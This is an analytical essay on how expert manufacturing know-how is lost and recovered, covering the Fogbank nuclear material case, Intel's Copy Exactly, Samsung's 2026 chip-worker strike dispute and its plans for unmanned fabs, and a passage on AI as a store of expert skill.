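MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied this idea to nuclear weapons. They argued that designers cannot tell from physics alone whether a weapon will work. They also need judgement, which they learn from experienced colleagues and from testing their own designs. If a country stops designing and testing, newcomers can no longer learn this way. Once the experienced designers have gone, anyone who wants new weapons has to reinvent part of the skill.

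Their evidence came from designers' recollections and from the history of how nuclear weapons spread. In one example, which they retold in The Independent, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join the new Los Alamos laboratory during the Second World War because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand people, many of them for engineering work that the physicists had underestimated.

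The Soviet Union and Britain had information about the American bomb but took longer to build their own. Los Alamos opened in April 1943 and tested a bomb 27 months later. The Soviet Union had a description of that bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but took four years from the summer of 1945 to test its own. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos, but took almost six years, from January 1947 to October 1952. These dates don't show how much design skill mattered, however, because both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium, and neither had America's resources.

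The United States has not carried out a full nuclear test since 1992, so some of the argument can now be checked. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026) quotes Ron Cosimi, a former test director, who says that much of what the testers knew passed "from one brain to another" and is now gone. A physicist at the laboratory estimates that a weapons designer takes five to ten years to become truly productive.

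But the United States never stopped training designers. Los Alamos runs a three-year course for 10 to 15 students at a time, and its scientists still study mock warhead parts by blowing them up without a nuclear explosion. It is also developing the W93, the country's first new warhead in nearly 30 years. The W93 doesn't contradict MacKenzie and Spinardi, who predicted uninvention only if design stopped and nobody replaced the designers. It also draws on designs that earlier generations tested, so it doesn't show that today's designers could manage without those designs.

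### Relearning Fogbank

The best-documented loss is the knowledge of how to make Fogbank, a secret material in the W76 warhead carried by American submarine missiles. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee had stopped making it by the early 1990s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US warheads, needed more of it to refurbish the W76. By then the agency had few records of the process, nearly all the experts had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for Congress.

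The NNSA recognised the risk. It planned to open a new plant in March 2005, which would leave two years to relearn the process. Until then, it would practise in the pilot plant. But it ran short of money for the pilot plant after 2003, and the new plant opened about a year late. The agency had considered an easier substitute in 2000 but dropped it, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. In a review of another warhead programme, the agency itself described the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" as often wrong.

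In March 2007 the NNSA discovered problems with the final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. The problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant on standby.

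The cause was that the new Fogbank was too pure. Engineers had reconstructed the process from historical records, but their version removed more of one impurity than the original process had, and the material needed that impurity to work, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which cites a Los Alamos journal. The original producers had never documented or controlled the impurity. Their successors worked out how much was needed and began adding it deliberately.

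Fogbank is therefore an unusual example of tacit knowledge. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be)" put into words. Polanyi's cyclist has a skill that words can't convey, whereas the impurity was easy to describe once somebody had noticed it. The original workers probably did not know that it mattered. If so, interviewing them before they retired would not have helped. The old plant kept making good Fogbank because nobody changed the process.

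The NNSA denied having forgotten the recipe for FOGBANK. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it blamed the normal difficulties of starting up a complex process, which retirements had made worse. The Center argued that the audit had found bad management rather than missing expertise.

The dates partly support this view. GAO noted that the delay in opening the plant was almost exactly as long as the delay to the warhead. If the plant opened in about March 2006 and was making good Fogbank by the spring of 2008, relearning the process at full scale took around two years, as the NNSA had originally planned. Still, the agency had allowed those two years because it knew it no longer had the expertise.

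People on both sides also had an interest in how serious the loss looked. Supporters of new warheads had cited it as a reason to replace the old designs, while Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, which looks forward to eventual disarmament, concluded that restoring production had simply needed "some emphasis".

### Why rebuilding is easier than inventing

Someone recovering a lost process knows that it can work. Engineers can also analyse a finished product even if nobody remembers how to make it, and the NNSA still had old Fogbank inside existing warheads. A society can also find a substitute instead of recovering the old method, and better tools make this easier. In 2000 computer models were not good enough to establish whether a substitute would behave like Fogbank, but by 2007 they had improved enough for the NNSA to start developing one.

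Existing stocks can delay a shortage. For another weapon, the B61 bomb, the NNSA needed a material it no longer manufactured and could not produce a satisfactory alternative, so it took the original material from bombs it was dismantling. A country that had lost a chip process could similarly take chips from old equipment until the supply ran out.

Published knowledge also preserves a great deal. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb using only unclassified information, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. They produced a credible design, but nobody built it, so the experiment did not test the engineering skills that Los Alamos had underestimated.

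Pakistan and North Korea have both tested nuclear weapons since MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote their article. Some foreign help spared them from rediscovering everything, but their success shows that a determined government can develop nuclear weapons even if it starts with few experienced people. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what such a government needs, including nuclear material, processing plants, money and institutions able to manage a huge project. An established state can replace much of this more easily than a new one can create it.

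### How Intel copies a fab

Chipmakers risk repeating the Fogbank mistake whenever they move a process to another factory. Intel's method for avoiding it, Copy Exactly, requires the receiving fab to copy everything that might affect the process, unless copying is physically impossible or a change would bring an overwhelming advantage. Before Intel adopted this rule, a receiving fab could choose different equipment and try to improve recipes while installing them, and its yield could take a long time to catch up with the original fab's.

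Copy Exactly puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a change. An engineer who wants to shorten the pipe between an etcher and its vacuum pump, for example, has to justify doing so, whereas under ordinary rules colleagues who objected would have to explain what could go wrong. A shorter pipe lets gas flow out more easily, which might alter the pressure in the chamber. The rule applies even if nobody knows in advance whether this would affect the chips.

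Engineers then compare the two fabs in stages. They first check inputs such as gas flows and temperatures, then how the tools behave, then wafer measurements after each step, and finally electrical tests and yield. If all the known inputs match but a film comes out thicker in one fab, the fabs must differ in some way that nobody has listed, and the engineers look for that difference before going on. Later improvements go to all the fabs so that they stay alike.

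Copy Exactly might have preserved Fogbank's useful impurity, but the NNSA had no working plant to copy, and its new plant had to meet modern safety rules. The method also depends on people, since engineers from the receiving fab learn the process at the original one, much as TSMC's Arizona recruits did in Taiwan.

Records alone are a poor substitute for a running fab because unmeasured conditions change over the years, as Kanarik pointed out. A company that reopened a fab after ten years might have every recipe on file and still need months or years to tune its processes.

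### What would have to disappear

Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats a nuclear weapons complex as a large system of materials, skills, institutions and shared ideas about what the weapons are for. Eroding tacit knowledge is only one part of dismantling such a system. Uninventing chips would likewise require losing the machines, suppliers and records as well as the engineers.

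No study appears to have measured how close any chip process is to that point. The comparison below is an inference from how the industry is organised.

| Where the knowledge is | Mature chips | Leading-edge chips |
|---|---|---|
| People | Many companies in Asia, Europe and America | Mainly TSMC, Samsung and Intel |
| Machines | Thousands of working tools, some of them decades old | EUV scanners from ASML alone |
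| Suppliers | Often several for each material or part | Sometimes only one, as for the mirrors in EUV scanners |
| Records | Textbooks, expired patents and company files | Mostly trade secrets |

A simple model shows why the number of companies matters so much. Suppose a process needs k separate skills, n groups of people have each of them, and every group has a probability p of losing any given skill during some upheaval. The chance that at least one group still has each skill is

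P = (1 − pⁿ)ᵏ

If there are 100 skills and each group has a 10% chance of losing each one, a single group has a 0.003% chance of keeping them all. The chance that every skill survives in at least one group is 37% with two groups, 90% with three and 99% with four. The numbers are invented, and real losses are not independent, since a war over Taiwan could hit TSMC and many of its suppliers together. But the model shows how the world could lose a particular leading-edge process and still have many people who can make 90-nanometre chips.

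A milder form of this loss is already happening with ASML's old PAS 5500 scanners. ASML can reverse-engineer their parts because most of the machines still work. Once nobody uses a model any more, its parts may be much harder to recreate.

Forgetting is also slow. The NNSA decided to make Fogbank again about a decade after production ended. Fab workers who refused to work for a ruler would still know how to do their jobs the next day, and the ruler could try to persuade or coerce them. Their knowledge would start to disappear only if they left for good or stayed away for years.

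### AI as a store of expert skill

Los Alamos National Laboratory now uses an AI chatbot, Terrier, to keep old knowledge accessible. Terrier searches more than two million documents on the laboratory's secret network and uses the results to answer questions. The project's manager calculated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue eight decades of documents. The laboratory has also recorded more than 100 videos of experienced staff explaining processes and decisions.

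These tools help people find what somebody wrote down or said on camera. Los Alamos estimates that a separate online collection of training material saves each new member of the W93 team 55 hours of searching. That is less than a week and a half of work, and newcomers to the field can need five to ten years to become productive. Los Alamos has not published a test of whether any of these tools improve a new designer's judgement.

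AI can also learn things that nobody has put into words. Software now recognises faces very well, though people still can't explain how they recognise them. It learned from examples rather than rules. Polanyi's argument is about what people can put into words, so it does not rule out a machine learning a skill from records of skilled people at work.

A study of about 5,000 customer-support workers by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond offers some evidence that this happens. The workers resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average after receiving an AI assistant trained on past customer conversations. Novices gained the most and the best workers gained little, which suggests that the assistant had passed on some of the best workers' habits. But the work consisted of typed conversations, so the training data captured nearly all of it.

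Fab work leaves a less complete record. Logs contain the settings an engineer chose, but often not the alternatives or the reasons for rejecting them. A video of a technician fitting a seal shows how the hands move but not how hard they press. The desk cameras in the Shenzhen EUV laboratory have the same limitation. Force sensors in gloves or robot hands could record some of what the cameras miss.

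Logs and videos would not have helped much with Fogbank if nobody had measured the impurity. An AI trained on the old plant's records would have lacked the same information as the engineers who worked from them. It might still have found the answer sooner by comparing the old material with the new and suggesting which differences to test. AI may therefore be more useful for recovering lost skills quickly than for preserving them, though this is a guess.

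A chipmaker could test whether an AI model can replace engineers' unwritten knowledge by trying to revive a process it stopped using years ago. One team would get the records and a current AI model, a second would get the records and the retired engineers, and a third would get only the records. All three would need working tools and technicians to maintain them. The company would then compare how many wafers and weeks each team needed to reach the old yield. No chipmaker appears to have published such a test.

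## Samsung's 2026 labour dispute: what a fab loses when workers leave

Workers can stop a fab by staying at home, long before any expertise is lost. In May 2026 Samsung Electronics, the world's largest maker of memory chips, came within a day of an 18-day strike at its South Korean fabs. Samsung calculated that it would need 7,087 people a day just to keep the plants safe and protect the machines and wafers. The strike never took place. A court ordered the unions to maintain normal staffing for that work, the government threatened to suspend the strike, and Samsung agreed to pay its chip workers some of the largest bonuses in the industry.

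### The bonus demand

The dispute grew out of a rival's pay deal. In September 2025, SK Hynix, South Korea's other big memory maker, agreed to share 10% of its operating profit with its employees for ten years, with no cap on individual bonuses. Based on forecasts for 2026, that came to more than $460,000 per employee, according to *A 45,000-person labor strike at Samsung's memory chip plants* (Gioino, 2026). Samsung capped bonuses at half of annual salary. Choi Seung-ho, the leader of Samsung's largest union, said about 200 employees had left for SK Hynix in four months.

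Samsung's unions demanded 15% of operating profit, with no cap, and a written commitment to both. The timing favoured them because demand from AI data centres had pushed up memory prices more than tenfold in a year. On 23 April 2026 they held a rally at the company's Pyeongtaek site, south of Seoul. They put attendance at about 40,000 and confirmed a strike from 21 May to 7 June, according to *Samsung strike could shake trust in chip supply chain, economist warns* (Jie, 2026).

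### One night shift in April

Many of those at the rally skipped the night shift that followed, from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., according to Reuters' *Samsung's chip output drops overnight as workers protest over pay, union says* (2026). The unions said output on that shift fell 18.4% in the memory fabs and 58.1% in the foundry fabs, which make chips designed by other companies. Asia Business Daily's *Memory Line Production Output Drops by 18%* gives the fall for each production line.

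| Chips | Site | Fall in output on each line |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Hwaseong | 33.1%, 13.1%, 11.3% |
| Memory | Pyeongtaek | 24.6%, 23.1%, 11.0%, 10.0%, 3.2% |
| Foundry | Giheung | 74.3% |
| Foundry | Hwaseong | 67.8% |
| Foundry | Pyeongtaek | 42.7% |

"Output" here means wafer transfers, an internal count of wafers moving along the line, according to TrendForce's *Samsung’s May Strike Seen Disrupting Up to 4% of DRAM Output* (2026). Each wafer moves hundreds of times over several months, so the figures don't show how many finished chips Samsung lost. Over an eight-hour shift, the lost transfers equal about 1.5 hours of normal work in the memory fabs and 4.6 hours in the foundry fabs. Samsung could have made up some of that work later on tools with spare capacity. It did not comment officially on the figures, and nobody else appears to have published a measurement.

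Asia Business Daily attributes the gap between memory and foundry to automation. A memory fab makes a few standard products in huge numbers and needs little intervention once the line is stable. A foundry fab makes dozens or hundreds of designs for different customers, and skilled staff have to step in at many points. This is plausible, since people do most of the work of introducing new products.

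But foundry workers may also have been more likely to skip the shift. The unions did not publish how many people were missing from each line, or which earlier shifts they used for comparison. Short-staffed managers may also have deliberately held wafers at points where they could wait safely, which would reduce transfers without damaging anything. Distance from the rally is a weaker explanation, because transfers fell less on the foundry line in Pyeongtaek itself than on the other two.

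The memory figure suggests that a stable line can keep most of its wafers moving for one night with an incomplete crew, but it is weak evidence of how the line would run on the eighteenth night of short staffing. A chip engineer cited by TrendForce expected tools to go out of use gradually if staffing fell, and thought that poor maintenance alone could cut memory output by 10–20%.

Samsung's previous strike, in July 2024, was longer, at 25 days, and union leaders expected it to cripple chip production gradually. It is a poor guide to 2026 because far fewer people took part. TrendForce cites an estimate of about 5,000, while Labor Notes' *Samsung Workers Strike for the First Time in the Company's 55-Year History* reports 6,500. In 2026 the industry expected 30,000 to 40,000 strikers, too many for Samsung to cover easily with substitutes.

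### Why a fab is hard to pause

A car factory can stop with half-built cars on the line and resume a week later, but in a fab, wafers close to a queue-time limit may be ruined within hours. Even when production stops, the cleanroom needs steady temperature, humidity and airflow, and the systems that handle toxic gases have to keep working. After the stoppage, engineers have to requalify any tools that have stood idle.

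Samsung prepared for the strike with what Gioino calls "warm-down" procedures, which meant starting fewer new wafers. A wafer scrapped partway through can cost $20,000. But starting fewer wafers empties only the beginning of the line. South Korea's industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, said processing a wafer takes more than five months, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Junggwan*. A fab that started no wafers for a week before a strike would have only about 5% fewer in the line. Staff would have to bring the remaining wafers to points where they could wait.

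The precaution probably also lost Samsung some production, even though the strike never happened, because any wafer it did not start in May was missing from its output in October. Samsung has not published how much it lost.

Restarting would have taken more time. TrendForce cites a Korean estimate of two to three weeks to stabilise the lines after an 18-day strike. The Bank of Korea also estimated up to three weeks if the memory lines stopped completely, according to Lokmat Times. The prime minister, Kim Min-seok, spoke of months. None of these estimates includes the number of people a restart would need.

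### From 4 trillion won to 100 trillion

On 17 May, four days before the planned strike, Prime Minister Kim Min-seok warned in a national address that a stoppage could cost 1 trillion won (about $665 million) a day, and up to 100 trillion won if Samsung had to discard its wafers, Asia Business Daily's *Prime Minister Kim* reports. Other estimates were much lower.

| Source of estimate | Possible loss | Basis |
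|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Over 4 trillion won in sales | 18 days of reduced production |
| Song Heon-jae, economist | Up to 10 trillion won of chip profit | A prolonged strike |
| Samsung's unions | 20–30 trillion won | The 18-day strike |
| Bank of Korea | About 30 trillion won | The strike, with up to three weeks to restart halted memory lines |
| Prime minister | Up to 100 trillion won | Wafers in process discarded |

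The estimated loss of 1 trillion won a day is roughly Samsung's entire operating profit, which was about 30 trillion won a month, according to Financial News (2026). At that rate, losing all profit for 18 days and half of it for the next three weeks would cost 28.5 trillion won, close to the Bank of Korea's figure. These estimates therefore make sense only if production stops almost completely.

It did not stop in April. If profit had fallen by 18.4% for 18 days, in line with the memory fabs' output that night, Samsung would have lost about 3.3 trillion won. JPMorgan's estimate of lost sales is not far from this. (Gioino also reports a JPMorgan total of 2.1–3.5 trillion won, including the cost of meeting the unions' demands. That is probably ten times too low, because the same article puts the extra labour cost alone at 7–12% of annual profit, which would be 25 trillion won or more.)

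The 100 trillion won figure assumes that every wafer in the line is damaged. At $20,000 each, that is the value of more than three million wafers. Kim Min-seok claimed that even a brief halt would force Samsung to discard everything in process. According to *South Korea's president is urging Samsung to reach a labor deal* (Tolomia, 2026), the union replied that earlier slowdowns had been planned to allow for maintenance, equipment checks and production adjustments, and accused officials of relying only on the company's account.

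The union's objection answers the claim about brief halts well. It is weaker against a long strike, because during a planned slowdown staff are present to move wafers to safe points. But the unions had announced their dates a month ahead and some staff were going to stay at work, so losing every wafer was very unlikely. Both sides also had reasons to favour large loss figures, which justified intervention by the government and indicated the unions' bargaining power.

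Kim Min-seok also threatened to use an emergency adjustment order. If a strike endangers the economy or daily life, South Korean law lets the labour minister suspend it for 30 days while a state commission mediates. The strike was planned to last 18 days, so an order issued on its first day would have outlasted it.

### The order to keep 7,000 people at work

Samsung had asked the Suwon District Court for an injunction on 16 April, a week before the rally, and the court ruled on 18 May. According to Korea Economic Daily's *Court Grants Samsung Electronics Injunction Restricting Key Strike Actions*, the order required safety systems, such as fire protection, ventilation and drainage, to keep running with the usual staffing, hours and care. It required the same for "security work", South Korean law's term for work that prevents damage to equipment or the deterioration of wafers. The court also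 barred the largest union from occupying the plants.

The court did not ban the strike, and it refused Samsung's request to stop the unions from urging people to join, according to Financial News' *Court partially grants injunction in Samsung Electronics labor union's general strike case* (2026). Each union faced a fine of 100 million won (about $66,000) for every day it broke the order. Over 18 days, each union's fines would have totalled 1.8 billion won, or roughly $21 per member for the largest union. Liability for an accident or ruined wafers could have cost the unions far more.

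Both sides claimed to have won the argument over staffing levels. The court order defined normal staffing as the level on "ordinary weekdays or weekends/holidays" (translated in Kim, 2026, *‘Maintain normal levels’ in court ruling*). The union took this to mean that weekend staffing would be enough on any day. Samsung insisted that weekdays needed weekday staffing, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Labor and Management Clash Over Court Injunction Interpretation* (2026). The court had not set a headcount. A labour lawyer had told Financial News that earlier rulings dealt only with whether a facility counted as a safety system, not with the size of a workforce (*Industrial Protection vs. Labor Rights*, 2026).

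The next day, Samsung sent the unions its figures. Financial News' *Samsung Electronics tells union that 7,087 essential workers would be needed* (2026) lists some of them.

| Work | People a day |
|---|---|
| Safety systems | 2,396 |
| Equipment and wafer protection: memory | 2,454 |
| Equipment and wafer protection: foundry | 1,109 |
| Equipment and wafer protection: research centre | 566 |
| Equipment and wafer protection: chip design division | 162 |
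| Equipment and wafer protection: not itemised | 400 |
| Total | 7,087 |

Chipmakers rarely publish such a number. It is about 9% of the roughly 78,000 people in Samsung's chip division, so in principle nine out of ten could have gone on strike without breaking the order. It averages about 590 people a day for each of the company's 12 production lines. Samsung would need about 9,900 people working five days a week to fill the same posts all seven days.

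Samsung's total is better read as an upper estimate than as a minimum, because it reflects normal weekday staffing for these tasks and the company had an interest in keeping as many people at work as possible. Its fabs already operate with fewer people at weekends, which supports the union's view that a smaller crew could do the work. However, the union does not appear to have published its own number, and nobody tested either position.

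During a long stoppage, Samsung would have needed fewer people to protect wafers once staff had finished or scrapped the vulnerable ones, though the equipment would still have needed attention. An owner willing to lose the wafers might therefore manage with a crew closer to the 2,396 who look after safety. That crew could prevent fires and gas leaks but could not make chips.

Lawyers disagreed about how far the court order restricted the strike. One told Financial News, in *"Maintain Normal Staffing," Court Rules, but Union Vows to Push Ahead* (2026), that the order effectively banned it, given how chipmaking works. A trade union federation official quoted by Kim thought the ruling covered only certain tasks and left the strike possible. A strike can still stop production if protecting wafers means only bringing them to a safe point, but it can stop very little if workers must keep processing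 them as usual.

### A settlement on the last day

The two sides reached a tentative deal on 20 May, the day before the strike was due to start. The labour minister took part in the talks himself, which JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026) calls highly unusual for a cabinet minister.

Samsung agreed to pay its chip division a special bonus worth 10.5% of the division's operating profit, with no upper limit. It would pay the bonus in shares every year until 2035 if the division earned more than 200 trillion won a year up to 2028 and more than 100 trillion won a year after that, according to The Online Citizen's *Samsung chip workers ratify wage deal with bonus worth up to US$400,000* (2026). If profit were just above 200 trillion won, the pool would be about 21 trillion won, an average of about $180,000 for each of the 78,000 employees. Memory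 workers would get more than the average because Samsung divides 60% of the pool according to each business unit's results.

The unions had asked for 15% and settled for less, in shares rather than cash. But just before the deal, Samsung was still offering 9–10% and insisting on the old cap. The strike threat helped, but so did the shortage of memory chips and the risk of losing more people to SK Hynix. Samsung would have had less to lose from the same threat during a slump.

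In the vote that ended on 27 May, 73.7% of voters approved the deal. Support was 80.6% in the largest union, where most members make chips, and 21.1% in the smaller National Samsung Electronics Union, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Performance Bonus Agreement Passed with 73.7% Approval*. Employees in the division that makes phones and appliances were to receive shares worth 6 million won, about $4,000.

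### What happened to the deal, and to the right to strike

Samsung had paid the workers who could stop its fabs and given the others very little, and the unions split along that line. By 4 June the largest union had shrunk from more than 76,000 members to 58,270 and lost its majority of Samsung's workforce (김, *삼성전자 초기업노조 결국 '과반' 지위 잃어…2·3 노조는 세불리기*, 2026). On 23 June the Suwon court rejected a request to suspend the wage agreement from another union, made up of employees outside the chip business (권, *법원, 삼성전자 DX노조 '임금협약 효력정지' 가처분 기각*, 2026).

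In December the National Samsung Electronics Union voted to reject the chip bonus and demand new talks, with more than 96% in favour on a turnout of 55%. All its delegates from the chip division resigned in protest (박, *삼성전자 전삼노 "성과급 추인 거절"…초기업 "합의 유효"*, 2026). The union argued that it had authorised others to negotiate pay for 2026, not a bonus lasting ten years. On 7 December Samsung refused to reopen the deal, which the union's own negotiators had signed (박, *삼성전자, 전삼노 성과급 재협상 요구 거부…"기존 합의 유효"*, 2026).

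The bonus encouraged other workers. By July, unions in the car and heavy industries were demanding large profit shares and protection against losing their jobs to AI, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026). Samsung now has another reason to pursue its plan for fabs without workers on the floor by 2030.

Courts have meanwhile restricted strikes in similar industries. Samsung Biologics, a sister company, grows living cells to make drugs. A lower court had protected three of its production processes as security work. In October, ruling on a planned strike, an appeal court extended this protection to all nine processes in dispute, as 전 reported in *법원, 삼성바이오 노조 2차 총파업 제동⋯쟁의 제한 공정 9개로 확대* (2026). The union objected that the court had in effect protected every continuous process that loses money when it stops, according to NewsTomato's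 *삼성바이오로직스 노조, 법원 파업 제동에 반발* (2026).

The appeal court did not extend the protection to cells that the company thaws after a strike has begun. The nearest equivalent in a fab would be a wafer started during the strike. If a court applied the same reasoning to chips, workers could refuse to start new wafers but would have to keep processing those already in the line, the last of which would take more than five months to finish.

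## Plans for fabs without workers on the floor by 2030

Samsung wants to run its chip fabs with nobody on the production floor by 2030. The target was public by January 2024, more than two years before the strike threat that some news outlets link it to. Samsung now shares machine data with more than 60 suppliers to train the AI meant to run its fabs. Physical automation is much less advanced. News of a Samsung team for maintenance robots came only in September 2026, and the company is still discussing with two rivals how to charge mobile robots. Samsung looks unlikely to clear the floors of all its fabs in four years, but it might run a new memory line with nobody on the floor most of the time.

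### A target older than the dispute

Samsung was aiming for unmanned fabs by 2030, according to SemiMedia's *Samsung plans to achieve full automation in fabs by 2030* (9 January 2024). The company was then developing small sensors to measure how evenly plasma covers a wafer. Uneven plasma etches some parts of a wafer faster than others. According to Shilov's *Samsung plans to eliminate humans from its chip fabs by 2030*, the system could already manage this evenness automatically, and the sensors fitted into existing fabs. Asia Times reported that finding the causes of defects was another priority of Samsung's AI plan.

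The target therefore predates both the 2026 dispute and Samsung's first strike, in July 2024. In June 2026, a few weeks after workers approved their bonus deal, some outlets began to present the target as a move against the union. Saleem (2026) made that argument in *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* but cited no statement from Samsung about its motives. Taiwan's TechNews (2026) ran a headline about no longer letting strikes choke the company.

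The dispute may still have made Samsung more determined to automate, but automation would reduce its bonus bill less than Saleem suggests. The bonus pool is a fixed share of the chip division's profit, however many people work there. If Samsung halved the workforce, it would save half the wages, but the remaining employees would divide the same pool until the deal ends in 2035. Automation could, however, reduce the damage a strike does.

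Samsung's announcement is vaguer than the Korean reports. On 1 March 2026, Samsung (2026) promised to turn all its manufacturing into "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030. It described AI agents for quality control, production, logistics and repairs. It also said it was gradually introducing humanoid and specialised robots to operate lines, move materials, assemble products and check hazardous areas. The announcement doesn't mention chip fabs, and Samsung also makes phones and appliances. Nor does it say that the factories will have no workers, so Samsung could keep this promise with people still on the floor of every fab.

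### Sharing data with suppliers

Samsung plans to make its fabs "100% unmanned" by 2030 and has built a system called the Data Sharing Eco Platform, according to the Korean newspaper ETNews (June 2026). More than 60 companies, mostly equipment makers, had joined the platform by the time of the report.

The platform addresses one obstacle to automatic diagnosis, the secrecy of production data. A toolmaker knows its machines well but may see little of what happens to them inside a customer's fab. Samsung now releases some of that data, and the platform combines and analyses it to train AI models. The models are meant to inspect equipment, predict failures and estimate the probability of defects, according to the Chinese news agency Cailian Press (2026). Samsung intends to extend the platform into an AI system that operates the factory, and has set up a computing centre in its chip division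 to analyse the data.

A supplier that can see a machine's data can often diagnose a fault without sending anyone to the fab, but this moves some of the work to the supplier's office instead of eliminating it. Samsung still restricts which data it shares.

Samsung is also building digital twins of its fabs, according to NVIDIA (2025), which supplies the software. A digital twin is a computer model of a real plant. Engineers or an AI system can use it to test a different schedule or machine position before changing anything in the fab. However, its accuracy depends on its data, and a model of machine positions and wafer movements cannot be used to predict what a contaminated chemical will do to a film.

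Samsung later formed an organisation to develop robots for its fabs, and its first target will probably be planned maintenance, according to *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* (Wang, 2026). ETNews (November 2026) confirmed that the chip division had a Robotics Team, led by vice president Lee Seok-won. The team's task is to automate the work that still has to be done by hand.

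### Plans at other companies

SK Hynix is also working with Nvidia and plans to build a digital twin of a fab to make the plant more autonomous, Cailian Press reported. The two companies are exploring whether AI agents could reason about the fab's data, carry out tasks and improve manufacturing decisions. The companies have not announced a date by which these agents would run a fab.

Neither TSMC nor Intel appears to have set a public date for an unmanned fab. TSMC already uses more AI in production than many companies have announced, so the lack of a date is a poor measure of its progress.

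| Company | In use | In development or on trial | Only planned or under discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Automated wafer transport, data sharing with suppliers | Fab digital twins, maintenance robots | All fabs unmanned by 2030 |
| SK Hynix | Automated wafer transport | Fab digital twin | AI agents that act on fab data |
| TSMC | AI for dispatching, fault detection and defect inspection | Generative AI to help engineers analyse process variation | No public date for an unmanned fab |
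| Intel | Automated wafer transport | No published trial of an unmanned fab | No public date for an unmanned fab |
| Lam Research | Maintenance robot controlled by a person | Equipment that maintains itself | No public date for unaided repairs |

In November 2025 Elon Musk told Tesla's shareholders that the company would probably need a huge chip factory of its own. Two months later he predicted that people would be able to eat a cheeseburger and smoke a cigar inside it, because the wafers would be so well sealed off from the room. Better seals would make a fab easier for robots to work in, since the particles they shed would do less harm. But they would also make it easier for people to work in, so better seals would not by themselves reduce the number of workers.

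Humanoid robots are attractive because existing tools have handles, screws and panels meant for human hands. No chipmaker appears to have published results from a humanoid repairing tools in a working fab.

### Agreeing on a charger

Wheeled robots are further along, and GlobalFoundries already has dozens in Singapore. But the industry has not settled some of the basics, such as common charging standards. Samsung, SK Hynix and the American memory maker Micron were reportedly working on these in November 2026 (Chen, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*).

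A fab that buys robots from three makers may currently need three kinds of charging station. Uko (2026) explains in *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging* that one station could serve them all under a common standard. The talks on a standard cover batteries, connectors, charging hardware and battery management software. A later standard might also link charging to the fab's production schedule, so that robots don't all recharge when the line is busiest.

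The talks between Samsung, SK hynix and Micron involved only working-level staff and had no approved specification or schedule, according to EconoTimes' *Working-Level Staff at Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Discuss Shared Fab Robot* (2026). The companies had not decided which parts of a charging system the standard should cover. Some older fabs, where people still carry wafer boxes, would benefit most. A fab can use robots without a shared charger, so the talks need not delay Samsung. The talks suggest that the companies expect to buy many more robots but are still preparing to do so.

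### Four ways to need fewer skilled people

Software that makes decisions puts desk jobs at risk first. It could replace many of the technicians who monitor wafer flow and respond to alarms, and do part of the work of process and yield engineers. It also has the most evidence behind it. TSMC uses AI to help decide which wafers to process next, and language models have tuned simple recipes and drafted failure reports. But most published tests used simulations or prepared cases, and no chipmaker appears to have published how many jobs such software has eliminated.

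Robots would replace equipment technicians and some of the facilities staff who make daily rounds. Overhead vehicles already do most of the wafer carrying that people once did in modern fabs. The evidence that robots can do maintenance is limited to a few scheduled jobs that Lam's robot does under human control. Nobody appears to have published a trial in which a robot dealt with an unforeseen fault in a production tool without human help.

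To recover from a breakdown, a fab needs both a correct diagnosis and a physical repair. Suppose software correctly diagnoses 90% of faults without help, and robots can carry out 50% of the repairs. If the two are independent, the fab fixes 45% of its faults without people (0.9 × 0.5). Better robots would then help much more than better software, because robots that could do 90% of the repairs would raise this share to 81%, while perfect diagnosis would raise it only to 50%.

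Fabs could also keep human technicians and use AI to replace the expertise they now need. A technician would wear a camera and a headset, and the AI would explain which panel to open, what to measure and what to do next. This guidance would reduce the need for specialists and shorten technicians' training. Bosch has tested a similar arrangement with a remote human expert instead of an AI. The best evidence for AI guidance is still the study of customer-support workers, whose job involved only typing. Even with AI instructions, new technicians would still have to learn physical skills, such as feeling when a screw is tight enough.

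This approach could spread sooner than capable robots because it does not need robotic hands. It would not help Samsung meet its target, since someone would still be on the floor, but it would make that person much easier to replace.

Toolmakers can eliminate other jobs by redesigning the machines. ASML has already redesigned its EUV light sources so that they can be resupplied with tin without a shutdown. Toolmakers could also put parts that wear out in cartridges that a simple robot can pull out, so the robot wouldn't need a technician's dexterity. Redesign may be the most dependable way to automate planned maintenance, but it is slow because fabs keep tools for decades and chipmakers have to requalify a redesigned tool before using it to make products.

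### AI agents in a simulated factory

*LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could run a small factory. The test used a simulated demonstration line in which a hexagonal conveyor connects six stations. The stations put up to five wooden blocks on a plate, inspect the result, take faulty products apart and deliver good ones.

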